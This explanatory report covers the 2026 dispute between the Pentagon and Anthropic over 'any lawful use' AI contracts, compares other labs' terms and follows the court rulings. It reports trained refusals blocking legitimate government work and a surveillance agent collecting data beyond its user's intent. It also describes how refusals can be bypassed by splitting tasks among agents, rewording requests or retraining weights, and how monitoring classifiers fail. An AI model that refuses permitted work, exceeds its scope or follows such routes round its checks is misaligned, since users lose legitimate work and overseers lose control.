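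This proposal covers the information used to make a decision, which the launch ban does not address. Its second part is particularly sensible, since a rested operator's performance in a quiet laboratory is a poor guide to how a watch officer will perform at three in the morning. This is also a good time to adopt the proposal, because the United States is replacing almost all of its strategic nuclear forces, at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, and building in a separate sensor feed now would be cheaper than adding one later.

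The proposal also has weaknesses. It sets no score that would disqualify a model, so a headquarters could complete the assessment, record a serious risk and proceed. Strategic Command would help judge systems it wants to use. The federation would add the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves nuclear requirements. This would bring more expertise but little independence. No assessment can measure false alarms that occur once in several decades.

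The fiscal 2026 act already orders a common assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues found that this threshold leaves a gap that could be serious for nuclear command. An AI tool for a small missile-warning crew could fall below it, while a program that drafts routine emails for thousands of staff would exceed it. The first assessments are not due until January 2028.

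### Would stricter rules slow useful modernisation?

Opponents of stricter rules have a reasonable case. Rivals are building autonomous weapons, and some American defence leaders have said that the United States may have to follow. Armed forces also want these weapons because, as the war in Ukraine has shown, jamming cuts the link to a remotely piloted drone, but an autonomous one can continue. In nuclear command, better processing of sensor data could give a president more time to decide. NSPM-11 makes the general argument about bureaucracy. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the Senate's approach to defence innovation at times more rigid than the House's.

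The strength of the case depends on the rule. A ban on AI launch decisions would restrict the Pentagon very little, since its nuclear commander had already promised to keep people in charge of them. Keeping records and reporting incidents takes some work, but it also helps engineers fix the product. A ban on all AI in nuclear targeting could be much more restrictive. The statutory definition of AI that NSPM-11 adopts covers machines that make predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives, and a ban with a definition that broad might cover ordinary software that has matched weapons to targets for years. Gillibrand's aim would be easier to defend if the ban applied only to models whose recommendations planners can't reproduce and check.

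The claim that the senior review causes delay is hard to test because the Pentagon doesn't publish how many reviews it conducts or how long they take. It exempts most defensive weapons from the review and can waive the review for others in an emergency. If the review still delays good weapons, the Pentagon could support its argument by releasing those figures.

A better objection to writing detailed rules into statute is that they can become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review it. Expiry would suit requirements for testing and software updates, but would be much less suited to a ban on AI launch decisions, because the reasons for keeping that decision with a person don't depend on which model is current.

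## The "any lawful use" clause and the limits AI companies sought

American law bans few military uses of AI, but a supplier can forbid a use in its contract. AI companies normally attach a usage policy that lists things customers may not do with a model, even if they are legal. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove those lists from its contracts, and Anthropic refused to give up the last two items on its list.

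### What the clause does

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the company's lawsuits.

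The "any lawful use" clause permits whatever the law permits on the day of use and sets no limits of its own, so what it permits changes whenever the law does. It will not permit AI launch decisions if Congress enacts the Senate's proposed ban on them, and it will permit more surveillance if Congress repeals a limit on it, without any change to the contract. Defense One points out that under the clause, AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

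It is less clear whether the department's own policy counts as law here. Even if it does, Pentagon leaders can rewrite Directive 3000.09 or waive its reviews, so it gives a supplier little protection. In a January speech that LexBlog quotes, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI used securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department", but did not mention policy. The Pentagon had not released its standard wording when LexBlog wrote, and no official version appears to have come out since.

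A similar clause may reach civilian agencies. The law firm Thompson Hine describes one that would require a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause does not define that phrase. A contractor that uses another company's model would also be responsible for that company's compliance.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

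In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

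Anthropic had a head start because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026, the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

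The demand for "all lawful uses" came up in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

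Amodei (2026) explains the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people "out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He thinks they may prove critical to national defence, but he objects to using current models to run them because the models are too unreliable. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

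His objection to mass surveillance would still apply to a model that never made a mistake. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life. Better models would therefore strengthen the case for the limit on surveillance, though they would weaken the case for the first limit.

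Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

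On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Amodei refused those terms the same day. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as complaining that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit. The designation came next, followed by the lawsuits.

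If the Pentagon intended neither use, the limits should hardly have constrained it. One official objected that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception", and a commander who had to check each supplier's list during a battle would have a real problem. But Parnell's statement is hard to reconcile with what the department was doing. It had just ordered agents for "kill chain execution" in its strategy, and it was running a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. Parnell may have been referring only to weapons with no human involvement at all. Either way, a spokesman's statement of intent does not bind the next defense secretary, while a contract term at least stays in force until someone renegotiates it.

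### The missile-attack question

The two sides give incompatible accounts of one exchange in these talks. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

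The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports a second version, from a defence official. In it, the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting takes place in January, and Amodei replies, roughly, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out.

Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence "and similar uses". Michael stood by his account in a court declaration in March. He dated the meeting to 4 December and said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call in real time for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

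The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If a company offers exceptions for uses not yet listed, someone has to request them, and Michael may have taken this to mean a telephone call during an attack. People who weren't in the room can't know what Amodei said. Anthropic's claim about its drafts is easier to check, because the two men exchanged them by email.

The call would not have mattered much in practice, because Anthropic cannot shut down or alter a model it has already delivered to the Pentagon. Officers could have used Claude first and argued about the contract afterwards, and only a refusal by the model could have stopped them. Interceptors also run on dedicated guidance software that reacts far faster than a language model, so Claude would most likely have been used for analysis or planning.

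### What the other companies agreed to

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms first. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that it had agreed to "all lawful use" at every classification level. OpenAI announced a deal late on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline, as Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, recounts. Google followed in late April. On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals for classified networks; it now lists eight companies, including those three.

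| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons | No "mass domestic surveillance" | Amodei's statement; full drafts unpublished |
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | Not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Not to be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" | OpenAI's own excerpts; full contract unpublished |
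| Google | "any lawful government purpose" | "should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control" | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Press reports; contract unpublished |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | "all lawful use" | Unpublished | Unpublished | Press reports |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection, Oracle | "lawful operational use" | Unpublished | Unpublished | Pentagon announcement |

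OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language on weapons is much narrower than the red line, because it rules out autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. A swarm that passed the Pentagon's senior review could therefore comply with the contract and still cross OpenAI's red line.

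OpenAI also says its contract locks in the standards of early 2026, so later changes in law or policy would not loosen them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, highlight the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". Lawyers would normally read "applicable law" as the law in force when someone uses the system. The published excerpt gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the published words support it only weakly.

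On 2 March OpenAI added stronger terms on surveillance. They prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI's page records no later amendment.

Google's limits are weaker than they look. The Next Web quotes the contract as stating that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two purposes, which reads more like advice than a prohibition. The phrase about human oversight comes at the end of the sentence, so a lawyer could argue that the contract also permits domestic mass surveillance with human oversight. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist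 at Google DeepMind, as saying that Google "can't veto usage" and relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Two months earlier, Google had set a different kind of limit by withdrawing from the drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can easily enforce its own decision not to build a product, but that does not stop a customer from using a general-purpose model for the same job.

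Much less is public about the other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one company, which it does not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, asked Hegseth on 6 July for all eight contracts. She asked whether the terms were identical and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. In September The Intercept had one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks and was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents. Like many of the files, the OpenAI contract was heavily redacted.

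By then the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

### Enforcing a limit through the contract

A supplier can try to enforce a limit through its contract, through how it deploys the model, or by training the model to refuse. A contract term works only if the supplier finds out about a breach and is willing to act on it. The court describes Anthropic's military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic was badly placed to detect breaches because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies' platforms.

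A supplier that cannot see how its model is used has to ask, and the question can be held against it. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Albergotti reports, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern. Michael later cited a query of this kind in the memo that justified the supply chain designation.

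A supplier that discovers a breach can end the contract, as OpenAI says it could. Ending it would not undo an attack or erase a file on a person, and the supplier could lose its other government work. In a June memorandum, the White House told agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. Under that policy, no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense reads the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic, and the exceptions as leaving room for the NSA's use of Claude Mythos. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns suppliers more generally that the memorandum applies to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

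### Enforcing it through the deployment

Whoever runs the computers that host a model can watch its use and block some of it. Anthropic gave up most of that ability with Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. A monitor scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A delivered model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before they approve it.

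OpenAI kept more control. It runs its models only in the cloud, with its own classifiers (programs that check requests or answers for forbidden uses), and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says that other laboratories weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, and the court's description of Claude Gov partly supports this claim. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

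Cloud hosting makes some weapons harder to build, because a drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. OpenAI goes too far when it argues from this that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. While the link works, an agent in the cloud could choose a target and send its coordinates to a drone that has no language model.

Classifiers also have trouble telling a forbidden request from an ordinary one. "Rank these vehicles by threat" could come from an analyst writing a report or from a program that fires at whatever is first on the list. The problem is worse when forbidden requests are rare, as real attacks are in missile warning. Suppose users send ten million requests, of which ten are forbidden. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary request in 1,000 will raise about 10,000 flags, only nine of them correct. The volume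 is realistic, since GenAI.mil's users sent tens of millions of prompts in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Blocking every flagged request would stop about 10,000 legitimate ones, some perhaps urgent, while only reporting them would require someone with a clearance to read them all.

The Pentagon has a fair objection to a supplier's off switch, because an enemy could hijack it or a faulty update could trigger it in a crisis. But OpenAI relies on the same ability to block requests to enforce its limits. The June memorandum targets any such ability that a company holds without the government's knowledge and approval, so OpenAI's safeguards may now depend on the government's consent. Google has already agreed to help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

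### Enforcing it by training the model to refuse

Refusals trained into a model stay with it, even on a network the supplier cannot access. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's restrictions were partly trained into Claude. It is unclear how much of that training remained in Claude Gov. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technologically, which suggests that the training was not a dependable barrier.

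Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A model that would not estimate casualties would be little use to military planners trying to reduce them.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a document amending OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. On 6 February, both sides signed a form accepting an amendment with the same number as that document. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed version does not contain it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked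 as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever version the two sides signed, the Pentagon evidently wanted the clause. The clause is flawed because a refusal rate includes refusals of unlawful orders as well as refusals of sensible requests.

A model that reliably refuses an obvious request may not recognise the same job when it is split among several agents. For example, one agent could find vehicles in a photograph, a second could rank them, and a third could turn the top entry into a message for a weapon, without any of them receiving an order to choose and kill. Rewording can also change a model's answer, as the crisis simulations showed, and a customer with access to the model's internal parameters can retrain it to stop refusing.

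### Four cases

| Case | Under "any lawful use" | Under Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| An interceptor that fires at incoming missiles automatically | Allowed | Allowed, by an exception |
| A drone swarm that chooses its own targets | Allowed, if it passes the Pentagon's review or gets a waiver | Forbidden if Claude chooses and attacks without a person |
| Analysis of purchased data on Americans | Largely allowed | Forbidden if it amounts to mass surveillance |
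| An agent that drafts nuclear strike options | Allowed | Allowed |

These verdicts assume that the use complies with the law of war and other existing law.

#### The interceptor

Without the exception that Anthropic says it offered, Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon would cover automatic missile interceptors, because they select and engage targets by themselves. The exception's phrase "similar uses" is still a problem, because a commander could describe destroying a launcher before it fires as missile defence. An exception meant for shooting down warheads could then let Claude choose targets on enemy territory.

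#### The swarm

No American law bans a swarm that hunts for missile launchers, as Warren points out. Anthropic's limit would ban one, but the word "entirely" in Amodei's definition makes this open to dispute, because a commander who picks the search area and launches the swarm has taken some part in the attack. The Pentagon's directive would still class the swarm as autonomous, because it needs no further human intervention after activation. A contract would have been clearer if it had used the directive's definition instead of relying on "the loop".

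In its bid for a small part of the swarm contest, OpenAI limited its model to translating spoken commands into digital instructions. The model would not be used for drone control, weapon integration or target selection. This limit is sensible, but if an officer says "the second truck" and two trucks could fit that description, the model in effect selects the target when it translates the command.

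#### The purchased data

Suppose a security office wants to know who has been lingering near missile silos. It buys location records from phone apps and gives them to an agent. The agent finds 300 phones that stopped nearby more than once, traces them to home addresses, matches the addresses to property records and produces a list of names. It then adds the phones that often travel with those 300, because the office mentioned associates in its instructions.

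The office may have broken no law, since each record was for sale. Anthropic's limit would apply only if this counts as "mass" surveillance, and the company has published no threshold for that. OpenAI's amended terms address purchased data more directly, but cover only "deliberate" tracking. That word is hard to apply to agents. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The office deliberately looked for the 300, but the agent added their companions without a specific request, so the office could say it never intended to track the companions.

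#### The nuclear strike options

Neither of Anthropic's limits mentions nuclear weapons. The ban on fully autonomous weapons would cover a modern version of Perimeter that detected explosions and launched missiles without human involvement. It would not cover an agent that narrows the president's strike options to three, because a person still chooses. It also would not cover an agent that judges whether an attack is under way or summarises the intelligence behind a warning. Amodei's list of approved work includes intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning.

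Amodei applied the same test to conventional targeting. He said in June that the reported use of Claude in the war on Iran did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). That test is met even if the human who gives approval is uninformed.

OpenAI's contract comes slightly closer to addressing nuclear command, because it bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that law or policy reserves for a person. That would include the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In February a senior defence official said that a human remained in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that no change was under consideration. The 2022 promise was broader, as it also covered actions critical to "informing" the president.

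It isn't known whether anyone has asked Claude to work on nuclear options. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. This suggests Claude had some role in nuclear weapons work, but it is not evidence of a role in command and control.

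Amodei's argument about reliability should apply here too. If a model is too unreliable to choose a truck for a drone to strike, using it to draft nuclear options is also risky, and the only added protection is that the president has a few minutes to notice what it left out. A limit written for this case would have to cover warning assessments and strike options as well as the launch. It could require that officers receive the sensor data by a path that bypasses the model, and that planners can reproduce any ranking of targets without it. Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon complied, since it could not see how the military used Claude.

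## Who should set the limits: the court cases and the arguments

When Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using Claude. It also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to national security. These measures went much further than ending the contract and buying AI elsewhere, which the Pentagon could have done. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

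### The designation

On Friday 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour after the order, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

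The official reasons came afterwards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a four-page memo, dated Monday 2 March, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle.

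Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar aims but different wording. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the newer one, section 4713, as rarely used.

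| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
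| Required finding | Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | An explanation to congressional committees | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which can wait if national security is urgently at stake |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |

The last row explains why there are two cases. Anthropic filed both on 9 March.

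### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

The California case covered the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (26 March 2026) opens by describing a public debate about whether a company or the Department of War decides what AI can safely do. The order blocked all three measures while the case continued, but left the department free to switch to another supplier by lawful means.

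In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael treated its statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon vetted and praised the company, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public.

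The government also weakened its own argument by telling the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms. If so, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses".

Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, as the Fifth Amendment normally requires. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier reply could have mattered because the main concern in the memo was mistaken. Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model that the Pentagon has already installed.

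Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" in the statute as referring to covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin did not see how stubborn negotiation would lead to sabotage.

Hegseth had also skipped steps. He asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered them. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the law requires. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

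Finally, Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result before his staff wrote the justification. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. In April, the White House talked to Anthropic about working together on the company's new model, Mythos. Those talks are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

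Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not supported it well enough. She also ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The Washington case covered only the exclusion under section 4713. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they expected the company to suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and called the questions it raised "novel and difficult". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to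 a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

At the hearing on 19 May, the argument shifted from sabotage to unpredictability. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the supposed kill switch, and said the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

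The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He gave three facts in support:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
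- A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then given the company a fair chance to contest it. On the free speech claim, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

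Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the word "not" is probably missing from the summary.

### Why the courts disagreed

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. "Any person" includes a company that means no harm, and "manipulate" can describe much milder conduct than "subvert". Congress already had the 2010 wording when it chose broader terms in 2018, which favours the Pentagon. But the newer definition still begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and a general phrase at the end of such a list can reasonably be read as covering only similar acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its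 ruling when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. The only refusal Lin described in detail involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She also wrote that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Both events are therefore weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. But the majority asked only whether the Pentagon had enough support for its judgment about risk.

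Their conclusions on free speech are harder to reconcile. Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in public during the same few weeks, so either could have led to the exclusion. The best test would be how the Pentagon treated a company that refused without criticising it in public, but no other company is known to have refused. Hegseth's own words and the lack of any recorded concern before the press coverage make Lin's account of his motives more convincing. On other grounds, the exclusion from Pentagon systems is easier to defend than the orders covering the rest of the government, which Lin also had to judge.

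The disagreement over notice partly reflects section 4713, which expressly lets the Pentagon act before giving notice when national security is urgently at stake. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision from nine days before hers. In that case, about the label "Chinese military company", the court required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for haste.

### What is in force

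On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

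| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful | None while her judgment stands |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin ruled that most of the agencies that carried it out had acted unlawfully | Civilian agencies can use Claude |
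| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government concedes that no statute supports it | Defence contractors can use Claude for other work |

The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her final judgment.

The Pentagon has therefore kept the power it most needed, control over its own systems, while Anthropic has kept access to the rest of the market. That access matters to the company, which estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Other suppliers have reason to worry about the September ruling. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply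 chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

### What the courts did not decide

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise, whether autonomous weapons are lawful, or whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Lin said the Pentagon was free to pick its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit treated balancing the risks from new technology as the defense secretary's job. The Pentagon can still refuse to buy AI with usage restrictions even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, and a Pentagon victory would not show that the restrictions were unreasonable.

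The courts also didn't rule on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it is still unknown whether the government could force a company to supply a model without its restrictions.

### The Pentagon's argument

The case for leaving the limits to the government has four premises:

1. Elected leaders answer to the public for the use of force, and companies do not.
2. A supplier's limit could cause a military system to fail in a crisis.
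3. A supplier can alter its model, so the military must be able to trust the supplier.
4. Existing rules already prevent the abuses that suppliers fear.
5. So the military should be free to use the AI it buys for any lawful purpose.

Accountability is the strongest of these points. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington, argues that accountable officials should define the terms of war, rather than profit-seeking corporations. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose does not decide how the country fights, as long as the government can buy from another company. Accountability also depends on the public knowing what happened, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab school.

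AFPI argues more convincingly that a company should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a veto over lawful operations. Replacing Claude takes months, and the limits would matter during that time. But the Pentagon had accepted both limits before it came to depend on Claude.

The danger of failure in a crisis depends on how a supplier enforces its limits. Commanders can plan around a written limit, as they plan around the maximum load of an aircraft. A refusal trained into a model is harder to plan for, because the model may accept a request in one wording and refuse it in another. The D.C. Circuit's concern is reasonable for trained refusals. In nuclear command, an unexpected refusal during a real attack would violate the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

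An obedient model is also dangerous, because it may carry out an order based on a false alarm. Contract terms that allow "any lawful use" don't prevent this. They also don't remove refusals trained into the model, so the military would still have to test it and keep another system ready.

The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation was wrong, and government lawyers stopped relying on it. They argued instead that Anthropic could hide something in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate. That was enough to decide the case, but it is less reassuring technically, because tests can easily miss a rare fault.

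Still, the same problem exists with every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case rested only on its distrust of Anthropic. A company that openly refuses a contract term may be difficult to work with, but one planning sabotage would have good reason to sign. Tests that don't depend on the supplier's honesty, and a second model from a different company, would give better protection.

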